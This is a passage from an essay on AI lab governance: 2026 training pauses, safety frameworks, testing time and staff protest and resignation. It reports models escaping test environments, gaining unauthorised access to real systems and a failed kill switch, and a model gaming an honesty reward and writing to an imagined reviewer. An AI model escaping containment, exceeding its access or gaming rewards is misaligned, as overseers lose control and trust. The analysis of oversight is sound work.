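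The timing suggests that publicity caused the pause, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives another cause. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, five days earlier. A kill switch also failed during that escape, and the right to stop a run is of little use without a working switch. Staff may have spent the five days arguing for a pause, or executives may have agreed to one only when the other incidents became public.

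After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

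Employees found the three incidents, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. The pause delayed Anthropic's work on unreleased models, and the company probably paused partly because it risked a scandal like OpenAI's. Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

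Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, was among those who credited the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with both companies' summer pauses. By Nolan's account, though, the incidents prompted both the pauses and the statement, so the two would have come close together even if neither had caused the other.

### What Anthropic did before the incidents

Decisions that Anthropic made earlier in 2026, before any public scandal, are more useful for judging staff influence. In February, staff noticed during reinforcement learning that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the training tasks.

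By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, faster than its staff could vet them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on, and allowed each back only after someone had fixed it.

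Bad publicity can't easily explain these decisions, because outsiders didn't know about the problems. There was a commercial reason to act, since a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, but the people watching the training evidently had enough influence to interrupt it. However, Anthropic later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

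Also in April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security holes. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. By August it had a similar arrangement for newer models. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers got models such as Fable 5 with safeguards on.

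Anthropic based the restriction on what staff had learned about the model's abilities, and lost sales as a result. At the same time, its security team led an effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, even though the company was racing a close rival.

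Fear of liability could have produced much of this anyway. If an attacker had used a freely available Mythos to shut down a hospital, Anthropic could have expected lawsuits and government action. The restriction also advertised the model's power, but publicity is a limited explanation, since Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about danger. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra too, after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. That two rivals made the same choice suggests a more general cause than one company's safety team, although both companies have safety staff who would have argued for restriction.

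### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

The clearest example of a published rule at work dates from May 2025, when Anthropic's testers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a biological or chemical weapon, though they had not shown that it would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time required stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for releasing a model unless its capabilities were far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution and released the model.

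The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. The classifiers used some computing power and blocked some harmless requests. In tests that Anthropic had published earlier that year, a similar set of classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. These effects were modest, and Anthropic could still release the model.

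California's law and the EU's obligations for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, and outsiders could not have known about the testers' doubts in advance. Anthropic had a reputation to protect because it had published the rule, but the rule came from its own safety work. It rightly required testers to have only a reasonable doubt to get the safeguards, whereas a weaker rule would have required them to prove that the model was dangerous.

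| Decision | Did safety staff raise it? | Cost to the company | Would outside pressure have produced it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Modest | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's training rollback and freeze, February–April 2026 | Yes, or staff close to training | Three days of training, then a month without changes | Unlikely, though better products were a motive |
| Mythos restriction, April 2026 | Probably | General sales | Quite possibly |
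| OpenAI's first pause, July–August 2026 | Partly | High | Probably, but perhaps a shorter pause |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Partly, after OpenAI's disclosure | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Probably |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Unclear | Training of its latest models | Probably |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | A planned release | Unlikely without the test results |

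The decisions that staff influenced most mostly caused little disruption, while the most disruptive pauses came after something had already gone wrong. GPT-6.1 is the main exception. The list also overrepresents successes, because labs like to announce restraint and have little reason to publicise a warning that executives overruled.

### Whether a company should decide at all

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson's broader argument would apply even to a company with a better record, because every lab earns more by having the best model on the market, and when one holds back, its rivals have a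 reason to hurry.

Jackson wants governments to have the power to keep AI models off the market. A reader replied that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI made it. But regulators already have this power over other dangerous products. They can keep a medicine off the market even if the company that makes it doesn't withdraw it.

Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, and OpenAI has promised to push for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that governments should immediately stop the creation of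 superhuman, autonomous systems.

Governments may not be ready to take over decisions about stopping or limiting models. According to Last Week in AI, Sam Altman said that GPT-6 Astra went through a formal review with the Trump administration before release, but a review does not necessarily let the government block a model. Days before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale in Europe, but not in the United States, where most frontier labs train their models.

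Jackson is right that this power should lie outside the company, but a regulator would still need people who know how to test the model and can notice when a result looks wrong. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that knowledge, and the company's safety staff would supply much of the rest. If the regulator could refuse a release, a tester's warning could stop it even if the chief executive rejected the warning.

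Outside authority would also deal with faults in rivals' models, which a lab's own safety team cannot fix. If OpenAI's customers replaced GPT-6.1 with a rival's model that had the same faults, shelving GPT-6.1 would have protected very few people.

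## When testing is shortened or a safety rule is changed

OpenAI's testers could stop GPT-6.1 because they found its faults in time and the company had a standard that the model failed to meet. Competition can remove either condition without anyone rejecting a finding. Executives may set the launch date first and give testers whatever time is left, so nobody finds the fault. Or a company may revise a safety rule just as a model reaches the threshold, so nobody has to act on the finding any longer.

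A rushed test is hard to recognise from its result, because testers who ran out of time and testers who thoroughly examined a safe model can both report finding nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have a 50% chance of finding a dangerous behaviour in four weeks, and that every further four weeks halves the chance they have missed it. They would have a 16% chance of finding it in one week, and would almost certainly find it in six months.

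### GPT-4o's week of testing

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. It also wrote the first version of its Preparedness Framework that year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply the framework.

The Washington Post reported two months later, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Some employees had complained, and one of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began.

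A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and had booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. In April the representative had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

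The fallback was a safeguard because the team could reject the newest version without having to get the launch cancelled. But it also protected the launch date, and it didn't help with faults that take more than a week to find.

OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o but admitted that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The team's representative said that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, before the launch, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His account suggests the problem probably wasn't confined to one model.

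The staff who complained objected to the schedule and did not prevail. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, so the episode does not show OpenAI releasing a model that its staff thought dangerous.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they now sometimes had less than a week for a new model, and that some researchers complained the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

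Four days after Semafor's summary, OpenAI published a new version of its framework and argued for faster testing. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these measured the right things. In the invented example above, automation that made the search four times as fast would raise the chance of finding the fault in one week from 16% to 50%.

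That is a reasonable answer for faults that automated tests are designed to find. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, since a small update to a well-tested model needs less work than a new one. If labs published the testing time for every release, outsiders could see how much of the cut this explains.

Automation helps less with surprises, and it can't speed up slow experiments. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. But more powerful models are available before such studies finish, so a lab that waited for the best evidence about each model would only sell outdated models.

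### OpenAI's rival clause

The April 2025 update also changed how test results limited the release of models. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The update let the company release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old scores already took safeguards into account, but it replaced a fixed score with a judgement on which leadership makes the final decision.

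The update also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The new framework put conditions on this. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that the rival has done so
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

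The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone plan an attack, a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead, so the refusal prevents very little. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because an uncontrolled model at OpenAI would add to the danger from one at a rival. Yet the clause applies to every category of danger that the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

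OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If five labs each decided that an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk was not meaningful, together they would add one percentage point.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group can therefore accept weaker safeguards because of what rivals have released, and the framework doesn't require an announcement unless OpenAI formally uses the clause.

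Fortune reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did not indicate in its announcement whether safety staff had asked for the clause, opposed it or had no say.

In the same update, OpenAI stopped treating two dangers as tracked categories with their own thresholds. One was a model's ability to carry out long plans without human direction, and OpenAI gave a cyberattack as an example. The other was a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI thought researchers did not yet understand either danger well enough, and it continued to study both. Fifteen months later, its models attacked Hugging Face. Cybersecurity was still a tracked category, so the change had not left cyberattacks uncovered.

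### A framework rewritten after the threshold

OpenAI wrote that its 2025 framework had no finished rules for Critical models, and that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, outside experts argued that the models responsible might already be in the Critical category, in which case OpenAI's own policy should have required it to pause their development temporarily (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, having already found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI had expected to make this update in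 advance, so it was late.

But OpenAI seemed to be tightening its practices. It introduced safeguards earlier in development, monitored more of the process, and used more computing power to study how its models reason. It told Axios that these measures were part of a wider tightening, not simply a response to the attack. The safety documentation it proposed in September for frontier training would tighten its practices further.

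A company that changes a safety rule when the rule starts to constrain it is not necessarily weakening the rule. OpenAI was under unusually strong pressure to look careful after a public scandal. A good test of the rewritten framework is whether it would still have required OpenAI to halt a model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic made the biggest change to a written promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

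Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment in February 2026. The company now promises to delay development in only two situations:

1. Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
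2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first promise requires a lead, which no company has in a close race, and a single careless competitor is enough to void the second. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold that its July policy uses to define a highly capable model. OpenAI was so close behind that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same threshold.

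Anthropic gave three reasons for the new policy. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure and defined the highest safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

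Anthropic had also made smaller changes as models approached the thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that its AI Safety Level 3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. The argument may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it understood the risk better or because it needed to comply.

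At least one revision tightened the policy. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also counted an expected doubling of that pace, which was the basis for the company's November declaration.

### Whether safety staff agreed

OpenAI testers objected in 2024 and again in 2025 that they had too little time, and both times executives kept to the schedule. Neither account describes executives seeing an alarming test result and releasing the model anyway. A count of overruled warnings would therefore be zero, even though staff lost the more important argument about how long testing should take.

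At Anthropic, people responsible for safety policy wanted the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy, advocated the change and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in the company's success, although he had publicly argued for such flexible policies since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the same TIME article, as relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the chief executive and the board approved the policy unanimously.

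Anthropic's rules let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rules don't require a vote or consultation among the wider safety staff, some of whom may have objected privately. Employees who believe the company should stop are also unlikely to draft the policy, so agreement among those who do is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

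Jacob Coxon's account, given after he resigned from Anthropic in September, is consistent with this. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months and was not on the safety staff, so he could easily have missed a compromise.

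### "If we stop, a less careful rival goes ahead"

The argument behind OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy is common throughout the industry. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. If this lab stops, at least one rival will carry on and soon build models that are just as dangerous.
2. That rival will take fewer precautions.
3. By staying at the frontier, this lab reduces the overall risk more than it adds to it. It reduces risk through its research, its example and its influence on governments, and adds to it by building dangerous models and hurrying its rivals.
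4. The lab has no better option, such as a short pause or an agreement that everyone will stop.

It follows that stopping would make the world less safe.

How far the opening premise holds depends on how far ahead the leader is and how long it pauses. The two companies' decisions about hacking give a rough estimate of the lead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI said in August that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. The companies use different tests, but these dates suggest that Anthropic led by about four months. With that lead, it would still have been slightly ahead after a three-month pause, but about eight months behind after a year's pause. The argument is therefore strong against an open-ended halt, which the old pledge might have required, and weak against a short delay. Both companies halted some of their training for weeks that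 summer and remained at the frontier.

Anthropic dropped the pledge because of a forecast that a careful developer might pause while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. It wrote in February, and repeated in July, that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing a rule before an emergency is more honest than abandoning it during one, but nobody had yet seen how rivals or governments would respond if Anthropic paused.

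Some evidence suggests that rivals follow a leader's standards. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies introduced similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the EU then required developers to publish such frameworks. But these precautions were fairly cheap. Anthropic said it could apply its Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of later safeguards.

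This evidence supports the premise that a careful lab does good by example, but it weakens the premise about careless rivals. If rivals copy more of a lab's precautions, it is less dangerous for them to take the lead. A lab can consistently hold both premises only if rivals copy enough to make its example valuable, but not enough to be trusted with the lead. That may describe the industry quite well, but it is a much narrower claim than the slogan.

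Nearly every lab can also make the argument truthfully. If five labs differ in how careful they are, four of them have a less careful rival. Only the least careful lab is wrong to use the argument, and it probably doesn't know that it is the least careful, because people know their own company's good intentions but mostly judge rivals by their accidents. Coxon said of Anthropic's staff, "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). If staff at every lab sincerely believe this, none of the labs will stop.

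### How careful labs can trap each other

An example shows how this can happen even if nobody cares about money. Two labs each decide whether to pause, and both want only to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. The percentages are invented.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 2% | 12% |
| **Lab continues** | 6% | 10% |

If the rival continues, the lab should too, because 10% is lower than 12%. This is Anthropic's argument. If the rival pauses, the lab should also pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which cooperation is best for everyone but only makes sense if you expect the others to cooperate.

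Let *s* be the chance that the rival pauses. The expected risk, in percentage points, is then:

- if the lab pauses, 2*s* + 12(1 − *s*)
- if the lab continues, 6*s* + 10(1 − *s*)

Pausing is safer whenever *s* is above one third. If the lab also values the extra revenue from continuing as much as a two-point cut in risk, it will pause only when *s* is above two thirds. Commercial pressure can therefore change the decision of a lab that sincerely puts safety first most of the time.

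Critics of Anthropic's change can use the same example. A firm public promise to pause gives rivals reason to raise their estimate of *s*, and withdrawing the promise gives them reason to lower it. Anthropic could reply that few rivals believed it would pause alone for years. OpenAI adopted its rival clause while Anthropic's pledge was still in force, which suggests the pledge had not reassured OpenAI much.

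### Anthropic's defence and the critics' answer

Defenders of the new policy also think that rigid promises can damage safety work. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would shut down the company, the people assessing it have a powerful reason to find that it hasn't. A rule written years in advance can also keep safety staff working on measures that no longer matter much. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

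The new policy requires Anthropic to be more open when a risk report relies on the danger that rivals already pose. The company must compare its safeguards with those of its rivals, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

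Critics answer that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was much firmer. Employees had described the policy to outsiders as binding, and some people may have joined or defended the company because of that. Mowshowitz argues that if a company can withdraw its central promise before it has ever had to keep it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the replacement. The new policy says that Anthropic will "strive to avoid" weakening its safety goals just because it has failed to meet them, which leaves the company to judge whether it has tried hard enough.

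Anthropic has the better argument about a promise to stop alone indefinitely, which it would probably have broken under pressure. But the critics are right that it could have kept a stronger commitment than it did. It could have promised to pause for a fixed period, say three months, after any finding that it could not contain a model's risks, whatever its rivals were doing. With a four-month lead, it could have kept that promise without letting a rival overtake it, and the pause would have given staff and outside experts time to act on the finding.

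A longer pause would require rivals to stop too, and each lab would need a way to check that the others had. Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have succeeded. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for labs to act together and for governments to help with monitoring and coordination, but it leaves concrete proposals on pacing for later. Such inspection would raise *s* for good reason, because a lab could see that its rival had stopped instead of guessing.

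## What staff can achieve by protest, resignation and disclosure

When executives shorten testing or loosen a safety rule, staff who disagree usually have no formal power to stop them. They can still protest, resign or tell outsiders what they know. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of such choices. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or object from within, which he calls voice. Loyalty, in his sense, leads some of them to stay and object when they could easily leave.

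Resignations can weaken protest inside a lab. Hirschman noted that when the parents who complain most about a public school move their children to private ones, school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. A lab's managers may be similarly relieved when its most outspoken researchers resign, and the remaining staff may be less worried about AI risk on average.

A manager has more reason to listen to an objection from a researcher who might resign and would be hard to replace. The threat of resignation is most useful before anyone carries it out, because a researcher who has left can no longer raise objections inside the lab.

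Some people resign and explain why in public. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its risks, as Fortune recounted.

### When a threat to leave works

Suppose a group of employees makes a demand that would cost the lab *C*. The lab would lose *L* if they left, and it puts the chance that they really would leave at *p*. On commercial grounds alone, it should give in when

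*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose staff want a one-month delay that would cost the lab $300 million. If 20 safety researchers threaten to leave and their departure would cost $100 million, the lab can refuse even if it is certain they mean it. If 300 people threaten to leave, including many who build the models, the loss might be $3 billion, because whole teams would be gone. The lab should then give in if it sees more than a 10% chance that they will leave.

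*L* is therefore large when staff are scarce and act together. *p* is high when a rival will hire them, since they can leave without giving up their careers. Pay in shares can raise or lower *p*. Employees who have to wait for their shares lose money by leaving early, while those who already own valuable shares can afford to quit.

Safety staff have little leverage without support from the engineers who build the models. They make up about 3% of employees by Olson's rough count, and a lab can usually launch its next product without them. An executive who thinks a safety team mostly causes delays might be glad if it left.

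A rival's offer also gives little leverage to a researcher who thinks every frontier lab makes matters worse. That person can only threaten to leave the industry, and the lab is less likely to believe the threat because leaving the industry is a bigger sacrifice than joining a rival.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known successful staff protest at an AI company was in 2018, against Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The number of signatories later reached about 4,000. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen people had resigned over the contract.

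Google told staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Fewer than 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company had signed, so a protest doesn't need a majority. But *C* was small. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, to a company with annual revenue above $130 billion, although executives had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Google's rivals also wanted to hire its AI researchers.

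The protest won a commitment on weapons that kept Google out of the work for nearly seven years, but it didn't stop Project Maven, which carried on with other contractors. Google removed the commitment from its principles in February 2025.

### The threat that brought Sam Altman back

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used much greater power for a very different purpose. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit board had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits.

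Three days later, about 500 employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By the end of that day more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

All three conditions were unusually strong. The staff had scarce skills, more than 90% of them acted together, and a rich company had already offered to hire them. If they had left, the board would have controlled very little.

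The employees used this power to overturn a decision by the board, which was supposed to keep the company's commercial interests in check. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Safety staff signed too, including Miles Brundage, an early signer who later led the AGI Readiness team, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

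Staff power therefore doesn't automatically favour caution. In 2023 the employees' demand matched their financial interests and what the chief executive wanted. A threat to leave unless OpenAI delayed a profitable model would probably attract far fewer signatures, because the signers would be risking the value of their own shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, the month Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

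Altman apologised within a day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published details of company documents that carried his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would release them from the promise unless it was mutual.

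This is one of the clearest cases in which disclosure changed a frontier lab's decision. The evidence was a written clause, the remedy was obvious and required little of OpenAI, and the company was already in trouble. Fortune (2024) described it that month as seemingly on the brink of civil war over its leadership and direction. But the decision affected what former employees could say, not how OpenAI trained or released models.

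On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at the company. William Saunders, who had complained of rushed safety work there, signed by name, as did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

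1. stop using agreements that ban criticism of the company over risk
2. provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
4. not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. None of the labs adopted all four principles within three months. Lawmakers later took up some of the ideas, and California enacted a version of the second principle 15 months after the letter.

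### The resignations of February 2026

Protest picked up again in early 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, for varying reasons. One explained the decision in a New York Times opinion article. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril".

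These people left separately and made no joint demand, so executives had nothing specific to accept or refuse, and no reason to expect that a concession would stop the next resignation.

### A statement the bosses signed too

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, was a collective appeal by staff on a much larger scale. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,171 a day later, and more than 1,300 by September.

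They wanted the US government to help develop "technical and governance tools", which could include ways to measure how much of AI research has been automated, or to check that a company or country that agreed to slow down had done so.

Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, co-founders of Anthropic; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jan Leike. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

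Support from senior executives made the request more credible in Washington, but it also meant that the signers put little pressure on their own employers. They threatened nothing and wanted the government to act. The statement attributes the lack of restraint to competition, as the companies do. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further, commenting that labs should start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

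The same people could have asked for more, for example by pledging to stop work on a particular kind of training unless their lab met a stated safety condition. The pledge could have taken effect only once 500 colleagues at the same lab had signed, so that nobody had to risk a job alone. OpenAI's 2023 letter shows how quickly signatures can accumulate once people see that most of their colleagues are signing. But some people who would sign a narrow request would not sign a threat, and many of the 1,171 would surely have refused to sign this pledge.

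### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon's resignation in early September reached a far larger audience than any before it. His post on X drew more than 115 million views within two days, according to Mills. Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. These counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

His job doesn't explain this, since he worked on pretraining, not safety, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to Fortune, his argument was hardly new, but the political climate had changed. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real companies that summer. Two senior Anthropic researchers also helped by publicly backing much of what he wrote.

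Coxon also gave up equity by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics think the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon could answer that he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's value. This was a good but incomplete answer, because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

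He also said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If he is right about Anthropic, more warnings inside the company would achieve little, because the staff already believe them.

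### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Robinson, who resigned on 3 October, was much closer to the safety process. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led transparency work on its safety team. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

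In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI's basic method of releasing a model, looking for faults and improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making planes or reactors safe.

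Robinson also explained why he hadn't stayed to push for change. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch's account of the essay, quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". On this account, the launch schedule left very little time to raise concerns, though nobody silenced him. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come partly from outside the company.

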